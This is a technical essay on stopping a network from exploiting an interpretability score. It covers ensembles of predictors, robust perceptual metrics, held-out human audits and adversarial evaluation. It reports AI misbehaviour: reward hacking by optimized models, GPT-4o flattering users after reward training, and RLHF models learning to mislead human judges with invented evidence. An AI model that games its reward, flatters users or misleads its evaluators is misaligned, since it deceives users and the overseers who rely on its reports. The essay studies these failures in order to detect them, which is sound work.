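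## Ensembles and robust predictors

A team worried about DreamSim's errors could train on several predictors at once, called an ensemble, hoping that a network can't fool all of them in the same way. The team could also replace DreamSim with a similarity function that is harder to fool. Both approaches have had some success with image metrics and language-model rewards, but errors that all the predictors share usually remain.

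### Combining the scores

Suppose four predictors give a unit 0.95 and a fifth gives it 0.55. The combined score depends on the rule.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.87 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.55 |

The mean of the five predictors' scores can be too high, because four mistakenly high scores can outweigh one correct low score. The minimum stays low as long as one predictor correctly gives a low score, but a single predictor that scores too low can hide a real improvement. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean is a compromise. If all five predictors give 0.95, all three rules give 0.95, whether or not the unit is clear.

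The minimum and the penalty only make sense if the predictors use the same scale. The constant of 0.16 in the MIS suits DreamSim, so a version based on LPIPS would need its own. Otherwise that version might always determine the minimum.

### Shared errors

Averaging works by canceling errors, so it helps less when the predictors tend to be wrong about the same units. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J predictors has error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

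error variance of the mean = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

Averaging five predictors with independent errors leaves 20% of a single predictor's error variance. If their errors correlate at 0.6, averaging leaves 0.20 + 0.48, or 68%. Adding more predictors shrinks the first term toward zero but raises the second toward 0.60, so the total never falls below 60%.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average. If very large errors are rare enough, the bound is √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the combined score. With 1,000 candidates and a single predictor, the bound is 3.7 standard deviations of that predictor's error. Five predictors with independent errors would lower it to 1.7, but with an error correlation of 0.6 they lower it only to 3.1.

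Disagreement between the predictors is an unreliable warning. In the example, the other 32% of the variance shows up as disagreement, but averaging removes that part anyway. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part cannot be detected from the predictors' scores alone. If every predictor overrates a unit by 0.1, the scores are the same as for a unit that really is 0.1 better. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as human answers.

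A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for language-model judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The true figure may be lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. When that judge is wrong, the reward models all appear to make the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided this problem by comparing models with people. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Five of the models were enough to reach 90% of that value. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was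 right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Kohli found that errors correlated only slightly more within a developer's family of models (0.44) than between families (0.39). The most similar pair of models came from different developers, Anthropic and Google. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, reports a larger gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more to the panel than a new prompt. But a correlation of 0.34 limits a panel to the equivalent of about three independent votes, however many families it includes.

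### Reward-model ensembles

Shared errors matter more under optimization, because optimization searches for them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments with ensembles. They fine-tuned five copies of a small reward model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects the data order and the last layer's initial weights. A larger reward model again supplied the gold score. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people.

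In best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall when answers were chosen by the ensemble's minimum score or with a penalty on the variance of its scores. When the labels were noisy, choosing by the mean did make the gold score fall, but ensembles still ended with gold scores up to about 75% higher than single reward models did on average. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a weak KL penalty stopped it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which clearly lowered the final score.

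Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pre-trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on real human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

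Ensembles of reward models with different pre-training worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original model's 90% of the time with the pre-training ensembles, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensembles, and 85.3% with single reward models. Combining the scores by mean, by median or with a disagreement penalty usually made little difference, but taking the minimum was somewhat worse overall.

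But some failures persisted in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

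The members of an ensemble mostly disagree near the data they were fitted to. Further away, they can all be wrong in the same direction. In the earlier example of answer length, five straight lines fitted to different samples of short answers would all keep rising after people had lost patience, so the minimum of the five would still reward longer answers.

Recent results support this view. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models reduces reward hacking, but that an ensemble with a shared bias leads to a language model optimized for the biased average. Afrin and Shihab compared combination rules by having five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and the disagreement penalty each picked one for 13. The test was small and used selection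 rather than training, but it gives no reason to expect much from a more sophisticated way of combining scores.

Sharing nearly all of the network between ensemble members can reduce the computation an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three output layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. However, members that share a network also share its pre-training, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles benefit from having members with different pre-training.

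### One metric, many versions of the image

An ensemble can also be a single metric applied to many altered copies of the same images. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) developed this approach in *E-LPIPS* after finding two ways to fool LPIPS.

In the first test, a program changed a photograph's pixels to match an unrelated picture as closely as possible. It had to keep the LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting images looked nothing like the originals. In the second, the program tried to make the LPIPS distance as large as possible with only small changes to the pixels. The distance reached 3.1 times the average between different photographs in the dataset, although the image looked almost unchanged. Both kinds of error could inflate an MIS, which rises with similarity to the strong images and dissimilarity to the weak ones.

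To make such errors harder to exploit, E-LPIPS averages over random transformations T:

E-LPIPS distance(x, y) = average of LPIPS(T(x), T(y)).

The transformations shift, flip, recolor, darken and shrink the images. Both images go through the same transformation, so two blue pictures that become red still match. Kettunen and colleagues also changed the network inside the metric. They added the changes one at a time and repeated the first test on 30 photographs. The table shows how far the program could move an image, as a multiple of the anchor distance (the distance between the original and the slightly noisy copy).

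| Version of the metric | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Plain LPIPS | 16.3 |
| Compares every layer and uses average pooling | 14.5 |
| Adds shifts, flips and rotations | 10.8 |
| Adds color changes | 6.3 |
| Adds several image sizes | 4.6 |
| Adds dropout, which switches off 1% of activations at random | 3.0 |

In the second test, the largest distance fell from 3.1 to 0.63 times the average distance between photographs. The program that ran both tests had full access to the defence and followed gradients through the random transformations.

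E-LPIPS gained this robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. It agreed with people's choices 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 70.1% for two versions of plain LPIPS. People predict one another's choices only 73.9% of the time.

When Kettunen and colleagues trained networks to remove noise and to enlarge images, E-LPIPS gave consistently but only slightly better results than LPIPS. With some network designs, training on plain LPIPS occasionally got stuck in strange solutions, which never happened with E-LPIPS. One random transformation per training step was usually enough, though a precise measurement takes at least 300.

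Kettunen and colleagues do not claim that E-LPIPS is safe against every attack. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, are skeptical of it because similar methods have failed to protect image classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues think metrics are different because an attacker can fool a classifier by changing only its final output, while fooling LPIPS requires controlling activations throughout the network.

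### DreamSim under attack

DreamSim combines three networks, so it tests whether a combination is automatically harder to fool. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) slightly altered the reference picture in each of DreamSim's test triplets to make the metric choose the wrong variation. They measured the size of each alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For a 224-by-224 color image, a size of 0.5 corresponds to typical changes of about a third of one brightness level out of 255, and a size of 2.0 to about 1.3 levels, which is still very hard to see.

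The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each metric agreed with people.

| Metric | No change | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| OpenCLIP alone | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 |
| DINO alone | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 |
| DreamSim (all three) | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 |

DreamSim agreed with people most often on unaltered images, but on images with the smallest change it did much worse than DINO or OpenCLIP alone. This is probably because it joins the three networks' outputs before comparing images, so a large enough disturbance in the most fragile network can change the overall similarity score. If DreamSim took a majority vote among the three networks, an attacker would have to fool at least two of them.

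### Limiting how much a small change can matter

LipSim, in the last row, is a replacement for DreamSim with a limit on its sensitivity. Its creators trained a new network to imitate DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet and then tuned it on the human choices behind DreamSim. They built every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. For an image x and any change δ, the network's output f therefore satisfies

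‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the same measure of size as in the table. Because LipSim also scales its outputs to length 1, a change of size 0.1 can alter the distance to another image by at most 0.1.

This makes it possible to prove that some choices are safe. If the reference picture is closer to one variation than to the other by a margin m, no change smaller than

m / (distance between the two variations' outputs)

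can reverse the choice. With a margin of 0.1 and outputs 0.5 apart, every change smaller than 0.2 is harmless, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

The added robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96% to 86%. The robustness that can be proven is also lower than the robustness measured under attack. LipSim was provably right on 63% of triplets for changes of size 0.14, but on only 11% for changes of size 0.42. Training for larger margins raised the 11% to 23% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 83%.

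Adversarial training doesn't prove that a metric is robust, but it can preserve more accuracy. At each step, a program finds a small change to the input that makes the metric perform badly, and the training procedure adjusts the metric's weights to handle it. R-LPIPS applies this method to LPIPS, with modest results. For distortions produced by neural networks, agreement with human judgments under one attack rose from 70.0% to 75.2%, while agreement without the attack stayed at about 83%.

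Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* by adversarially training CLIP's whole image network and then tuning it on DreamSim's human data. They tested several metrics on DreamSim's triplets, with two limits on the attacker.

| Metric | No change | Up to 4 levels per pixel value | Size 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
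| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

The LipSim paper had reported 62% at size 3.0, so the metric's measured robustness depends partly on the attack and the version tested. Robust CLIP is nearly as accurate as DreamSim on unaltered images. Even before tuning, adversarial training raised CLIP's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%, so robustness does not always reduce accuracy.

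Croce and colleagues also optimized an image directly, starting from gray and changing the pixels to maximize its measured similarity to a given photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result was noise, but with the robust version it was a recognizable picture of the photograph's subject. This is encouraging for the use of such a metric as a training objective.

### Choosing predictors for interpretability

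These attacks alter pixels, so a robust similarity function would help most when the explanation images are synthesized. For photographs, accuracy on unaltered images matters more, so LipSim's robustness would not justify losing ten percentage points. Robust CLIP would be a better choice. However, when Croce and colleagues used it to sort photographs into safe and unsafe ones, tuning it on DreamSim's data lowered its accuracy on safe photographs from 88.6% to 78.4%.

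Using several similarity functions would take little compute, because a program would have to compute each function's features only once, as with DreamSim. A set of photographs that DreamSim wrongly rates as alike would then also have to get high similarity ratings from, for example, a robust CLIP and DISTS.

But this addresses only one of the five ways to raise the score without making units clearer. If training cleans up only the extremes of a unit's ranking, every version of the MIS will be too high for that unit, just as all the reward models' scores were too high for lists. Changing only the random seed would help even less.

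The team should instead choose predictors that are likely to fail for different reasons. They could vary the human data by fitting one predictor to judgments of visual resemblance and another to judgments of whether things belong to the same category. They could vary the task by predicting how well people locate a unit's response in an image or answer questions about photographs with less extreme activations, though they would first have to collect enough answers to those harder questions. They could also vary the evidence by having one predictor compare photographs and another measure how well a short formula of concepts accounts for a unit's activations over the whole ranking.

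Because these predictors differ so much, the rule for combining them may matter more than it did for reward models, which were all estimating the same thing. Suppose a unit scores 0.97 on the ordinary quiz questions and 0.66 on the harder, less extreme ones. Training could raise the mean, about 0.82, by improving only the score on the ordinary questions, but it could raise the minimum only by improving the score on the harder ones. Combining different rewards is not enough by itself, since the image generator trained on both a preference score and an object detector still produced oversaturated colors.

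At least one predictor should be kept out of training to help detect when the network is exploiting the training score. If the training score rises from 0.85 to 0.97 while the held-out score rises only from 0.84 to 0.86, the network has probably learned to exploit the training score. If both rise to 0.96, the gain may be real or the predictors may share an error.

The held-out predictor has to differ from the others in its training data and pre-training. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained language models with a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data, and also with a general-purpose language model not trained on those data. The general-purpose model revealed more reward hacking. They also found that reward models with the same pre-training tended to overrate the answers that the others scored highest. By the same reasoning, a predictor built on CLIP or DINO would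 be a weak check on the MIS, because the MIS uses DreamSim, which contains both.

If the team tries 50 values of λ and keeps the network with the best held-out score, it has also selected for the held-out predictor's errors and needs another predictor to check the result.

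## Human audits that the training never sees

Even if the training score and a held-out predictor's score both rise to 0.96, the hypothetical team still has to ask people whether the gain is real. A held-out human audit is a test whose questions, judges and results stay out of training. The published human tests of the MIS cannot replace this audit, because they all used networks trained without the score. The team could use the following procedure on its network, whose average score rose from 0.85 to 0.97.

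### What to hold out

The MIS takes its images from ImageNet's training set, and training on the score influences which of them rank highest and lowest for each unit. The audit should therefore use other images, both as explanations and as queries. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would work, unless the team has already used them to choose λ. If a unit's top images look alike only in the training set, people will do worse with the new ones.

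The team should choose the units to audit after training, so that nobody can tune the network to them. It could also leave one unit in ten out of the loss term from the start. If those units become harder to understand while the others become easier, the unclear computation has probably moved into them.

The judges should be new too, since people get better at the quiz with practice. Zimmermann and colleagues barred crowd workers from taking part twice, but still had to discard about 10,600 answers from people who did so anyway. Anyone who looked at the units during training should also be excluded.

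Finally, the task has to differ from the one the predictor imitates, because four of the five ways to raise the score without making units clearer would leave people at about 97% on the original quiz. For the unit that responds to cellphones and slightly less to rulers, the top 200 photographs all show phones, so people pass the quiz. A different quiz could draw the strong query from anywhere in the unit's top 1,280 photographs, about 45% of which show rulers. If people are right 97% of the time on phones and guess on rulers, their accuracy would drop to about 76%, whereas it would stay at 97% for a unit that responds only to phones.

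### Tasks that elimination cannot solve

The less extreme quiz is the easiest change, but people can still answer it by elimination. The two tasks that Colin and colleagues designed avoid this because they offer no wrong option to rule out. In both, a participant sees a synthesized picture for one sparse-autoencoder direction, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it responds in each. The participant then clicks on a new photograph in one task and writes a one-sentence description in the other.

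To score a click, let p be the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked spot, and p₀ the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

score = 0.5 × p / p₀ if p is below p₀

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀) otherwise.

If a direction responds in a small region, p₀ might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.75. If the response is spread out and p₀ is 0.5, the same click scores 0.9. A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues treat that score as chance, but random clicking would average only 0.35 when p₀ is 0.8. Someone who always clicks on the main object, however, may score well without understanding the unit. The team should measure this effect by giving some participants explanation images from the wrong unit.

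Descriptions get two scores. Plausibility is how well the description matches crops from the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP, and agreement is how similar different people's descriptions are. The study analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

| Network | Clicking (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
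| Supervised ViT-S (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B outperforms the foundation models on every measure except confidence. Clicking scores correlated with plausibility (0.84) and agreement (0.82) across the six networks, and Colin and colleagues suggest that one of the two tasks may be enough in future. One task may not be enough for a network trained on the MIS, however. Plausibility depends on the nine most activating photographs, so the phone-and-ruler unit would get the top plausibility score for "cellphones".

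The team could fix this by having a second group use the descriptions. Each person would read one and choose which of two photographs, drawn from across the unit's ranking, activates the unit more. The network's activations determine the right answer.

The correct answers for the clicking task are less certain, because they come from a heatmap that is itself an estimate. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but SigLIP dropped clearly below DINOv2. The team should choose its heatmap method before it sees any results.

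### Which units to test

Measuring how the average unit has changed requires a random sample. But if training has exploited the score in only a few hundred units, a random sample may include too few of them to reveal the problem, so the team should also test the units whose scores rose most. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, on the highest-scoring units they tested in ordinary networks, people did about as well as the MIS predicted. If people do much worse than predicted on the units whose scores rose most, that would point to a problem with the training.

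A third group should consist of units that matter to the network's answers. Colin and colleagues took 559 photographs of different kinds of things and picked the three directions that contributed most to the network's prediction for each photograph. This method would rarely pick units that are clear but contribute little to the predictions. If average clarity has risen but the important units are no clearer than before, the team has found that training produced such units.

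The team must report the three groups separately, because pooling them would give an average that describes no network.

### How many answers to buy

As in IMI, 30 answers give a standard error of about 0.07 for a typical unit. The average over a whole network has a second source of error, because another random sample would have contained different units. If n units get m answers each, the variance of the network's average is

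(b² + (p(1 − p) − b²) / m) / n,

where p is the average accuracy and b is the spread (standard deviation) of true accuracy between units. More answers per unit shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more units shrink both.

An audit has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two networks at the usual 5% significance level when the true difference is about 2.8 times its standard error. The table assumes p = 0.8 and b = 0.12, with 2,520 answers per network in every case.

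| Units | Answers per unit | Standard error for one unit | Detectable difference between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 252 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 840 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The first row shows the design of the 2023 study. Zimmermann and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of 0.10, the smallest they considered practically relevant, with stricter error rates than the table uses. In their pilot, measured accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15. Adding the noise from 30 answers to the assumed spread of 0.12 gives about 0.14, so the assumption is reasonable.

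Spreading the answers across many neurons is better for deciding whether the network as a whole has improved. However, a pilot by Colin and colleagues favored sampling fewer neurons. They collected full data on 80 DINOv2 neurons and found that samples of 30 neurons typically missed the overall average by 0.014, while three answers on each of the 80 missed it by 0.028. The comparison somewhat favors the 30-neuron samples, because those neurons are a large part of the 80 used to compute the average.

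Thirty answers per unit are better when the team needs to know about particular units, for instance to check whether the score still predicts which ones people understand, because one answer per unit is almost useless for that. The thirty-answer design also gains more from testing the same units before and after training, because differences between units then cancel. If the true changes have a spread of 0.06, the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.06 to about 0.035.

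These figures ignore differences between participants. If participants' accuracies have a spread of 0.05 and each person answers 40 questions, the detectable difference with 2,520 units rises from 0.03 to 0.04. The team can avoid most of this increase by giving every participant a mix of questions about the old and new networks, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in their pilot, without revealing which is which.

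The nine-network study cost about $12,000, according to Zimmermann and colleagues, and produced 76,000 usable answers, or about 16 cents per answer. At that rate, 2,520 answers cost about $400, a little more than the $300 implied by the estimate for GoogLeNet. Participants earned $2.79 for 40 answers, which accounts for less than half of the cost. The rest presumably went on platform fees and on answers that failed the quality checks.

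For each task, the team could buy 2,520 single answers on the old network, another 2,520 on the new one, and 30 answers on each of 84 chosen units in the new network, for about $1,200. Three rounds of testing on two tasks would cost $7,200 if clicks cost about as much as quiz answers. They probably do, since Colin and colleagues paid $2.95 for a session of 10 to 13 minutes.

### When to test and what stops training

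The team can compute automated measures, such as the held-out predictor's score, as often as it likes, but it should run only a few human audits. One could take place when the training score is halfway to its target, early enough to save computing time if the gain is not real, and another at the end. The team would keep the third in reserve.

Before the first round, the team should write down what result would stop training. For example, training could continue only if accuracy on the less extreme quiz has risen by at least 0.03. With accuracy around 70% and 2,520 single answers per network, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.013. A network with no real gain would then pass about once in 100 audits, and a network with a real gain of 0.06 would fail about as often. A second condition could cover the units with the largest score gains. If the score predicts 99% accuracy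 for those units and people reach only 90%, training would stop even if average accuracy has risen enough.

Developers can easily dismiss an unfavorable audit result when no rule says how to act on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the chatbot model GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. A new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small test liked the model, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The company has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

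Someone outside the training team should therefore keep the audit questions and apply the rule. During training, the engineers need to know only whether the network passed. They should see the full results, including every failed round, once training is over and no decision depends on them.

### How an audit wears out

Suppose a network fails the audit, so the team changes λ, trains a new network and repeats the audit. The first result has then influenced training, even though no gradient passed through the audit. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that anything tested on held-out data after its first use may depend on the earlier result, although the usual statistics assume that it does not.

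Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple way to bound the damage. If the earlier results amount to k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k different histories, and so at most 2^k networks that the team could be testing now. If each has a probability β of passing by luck, then

probability that the network tested now passes by luck ≤ 2^k × β.

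With β = 0.01, the bound is 8% after three earlier pass-or-fail results, and after seven it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If the auditor instead reports accuracy to the nearest percentage point, which can take 51 values between 50% and 100%, the bound is already 51% after one result. Reporting only pass or fail is therefore much safer than reporting a number. These bounds are worst cases. New participants make it harder to benefit from the same luck twice, and a team that reacts sensibly will not search through all the possible histories of results.

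A rule that ends the project at the first failure leaks even less information. As long as every network passes, the team does what it would have done anyway, so the next network doesn't depend on the details of the audit. Over eight rounds, the chance that any network without a real gain passes is then at most 8%. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in one of their two methods, which stays reliable because results that are mostly as expected reveal little. Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a number with noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) drops the noisy number and returns only yes or no.

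Fresh questions help too. Zimmermann and colleagues prepared 20 quiz questions for each unit, used half and saved the rest for a later experiment. New photographs and units stop a team from tuning to particular ones, though the team can still gradually learn what kind of network passes this kind of test.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, shows that a test can become less reliable even when every question is new. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Companies also received data from the site. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of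 the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but the private testing is documented.

Picking the best of several audited networks would mislead the invented team in the same way. If ten equally good networks were audited with the less extreme quiz, the highest score would be about 0.014 too high on average, almost half the gain the stopping rule requires. Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and publishing every result permanently.

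The strongest protection is a final set that nobody uses until the team has committed to one network. It should have its own photographs, units and judges, and preferably its own task, such as having one group write descriptions that a second group has to use. If the network fails, the team can report the failure or start again with a new final set, but it cannot repair the network and retest it on the same set.

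If a team tested people at several levels of optimization and kept the best level, as suggested earlier, those tests would be part of training. The team would then need another audit to measure the network it chose.

### When the judges are misled

An audit can also fail because people are wrong in a consistent way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward meant to reflect human approval. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each one. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes.

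| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward fitted to judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The judges had not become careless. They spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote a few more tests than before. The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, and the programs had become harder to read.

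Later work casts doubt on how typical this is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models never saw the stories. A language model trained this way can learn to sound right but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general preference model, using a newer language model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness.

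They reran only that one setting and did not repeat the human study. In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, members of the original team say that such cuts are common in practice, and that they withheld the stories to imitate judges with too little time to check. Both sides accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. The numbers therefore show what happened with these particular models, but are a poor guide to how much models trained with ordinary RLHF mislead people. The flawed setup does resemble training on the MIS in one respect, because the MIS also leaves out most of what a unit does.

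The study also shows why an audit should ask questions with checkable answers. If Wen and colleagues had only collected approval, they would have recorded an improvement of 6 to 14 points. They found the problem because they knew the correct answers. Correct answers are easier to get for a vision network, since the team can compute how strongly any photograph activates a unit. A participant who finds a unit's photographs very clear can still choose the wrong query, and the answer counts as wrong. A rating of how clear the unit seems isn't checked this way, and by that measure DINOv2 would have come first in the table above.

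A checkable question can still be too narrow. The reward for programs was based on real tests, but only the two easiest for each problem, out of an average of 34. Programs that passed those two often also passed the tests the judges wrote, yet were still wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained on full correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The original quiz is similarly narrow because it draws queries only from the extremes.

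Confidence ratings are still worth collecting alongside the answers. For almost every network in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw photographs were right more often when they were more confident. If that link weakens after training on the score, the team should look first at the units where people are confident but wrong.

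## Adversarial evaluation of the predictor and the network

An audit of randomly chosen units measures how clear a network is on average, but it can easily miss a rare, large error. If the MIS badly overrates one unit in 10,000, a team that tests 2,520 random units has only about a 22% chance of including one of them. Training could still make that error common. Adversarial evaluation searches for the cases where a predictor and people disagree most. The invented team could run such a search on its predictor, then test the trained network with controls and by switching off units.

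### Two metrics and one pair of images

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed using two metrics to select the images that people judge. A program searches for two images with equal scores on the first metric and scores as far apart as possible on the second. If people see a clear difference, the first metric is wrong. The program then swaps the metrics and repeats the search.

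Their simplest example is the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model defines contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts from a background of 20 and a square of 40.

| Held fixed | Background | Square | Difference | Difference / background |
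|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ratio | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

The difference model fails if people see much more contrast in the first row than in the second. Seeing equal contrast in the last two rows is consistent with the ratio model.

For photographs, Wang and Simoncelli compared SSIM with mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixel values. They added noise to a photograph and then changed its pixels step by step, pushing one metric up or down while the other stayed the same. If g₁ is the gradient of the fixed metric and g₂ the gradient of the other, each step followed the direction

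g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / g₁·g₁) × g₁,

which is g₂ without the part that would change the fixed metric. A small correction after each step restored the fixed metric's exact value.

Ten photographs at ten noise levels gave 200 pairs, and five people, one of them a researcher on the project, judged each pair twice. At low noise they could only guess. At medium and high noise, they found it much easier to tell apart images with equal MSE than images with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better metric. But SSIM was still not a good metric at high noise, because some of the images with equal SSIM had glaring faults and the five people disagreed about which looked worse.

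*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) used the same method to compare LPIPS with a new metric called LASI. The two metrics failed in different ways, and the artifacts were smoother for LPIPS.

### Searching a collection instead of changing pixels

Changing pixels requires gradients, which many metrics lack, and the resulting images can look like nothing a camera would produce. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, avoided both problems by searching a fixed collection of images. Their method, gMAD, also handles any number of metrics:

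1. Score every image with every metric.
2. Pick one metric as the defender, and sort the images into levels by its score.
3. Within each level, find the two images that another metric, the attacker, rates furthest apart.
4. Repeat this for every level, attacker and defender.
5. Have people compare the two images in each pair.

The 16 metrics and six levels gave 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs from 94,880 distorted images. A collection ten times as large would give the same number of pairs, so searching more images requires more computing time but no extra human answers.

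Ma and colleagues had 31 people compare the pairs, then ranked the metrics on how well they exposed other metrics' errors and how well they withstood attack. MS-SSIM came first on both. Metrics fitted to human ratings by machine learning generally did poorly, although they do very well on small rating datasets. Ma and colleagues suspect that those datasets contain too few images to represent real photographs.

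The same metric can rank differently as an attacker and as a defender. A metric that is accurate on most images but badly wrong on a few will be a strong attacker and a weak defender, which would be worrying if it were used as a training objective.

Researchers still use gMAD. *SHAMISA* (2026) applies it to a collection with no human ratings, and *Viewport-Unaware Blind Omnidirectional Image Quality Assessment* (2026) applies it to 360-degree pictures. *Image Quality Assessment* (2022) tested nine metrics on 720 pairs with 25 people. It says a metric has overfitted if it does well on standard datasets but poorly in gMAD. The MIS has passed only tests on standard datasets.

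### Training on the failures

The pairs that expose a metric's errors can also help to correct them. Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, built a no-reference metric and used nine full-reference metrics to search 100,000 distorted images for pairs that might expose its errors. Fifteen people rated the images in up to 1,080 pairs, and Wang and Ma fine-tuned the metric on these ratings along with its original data, then repeated the search.

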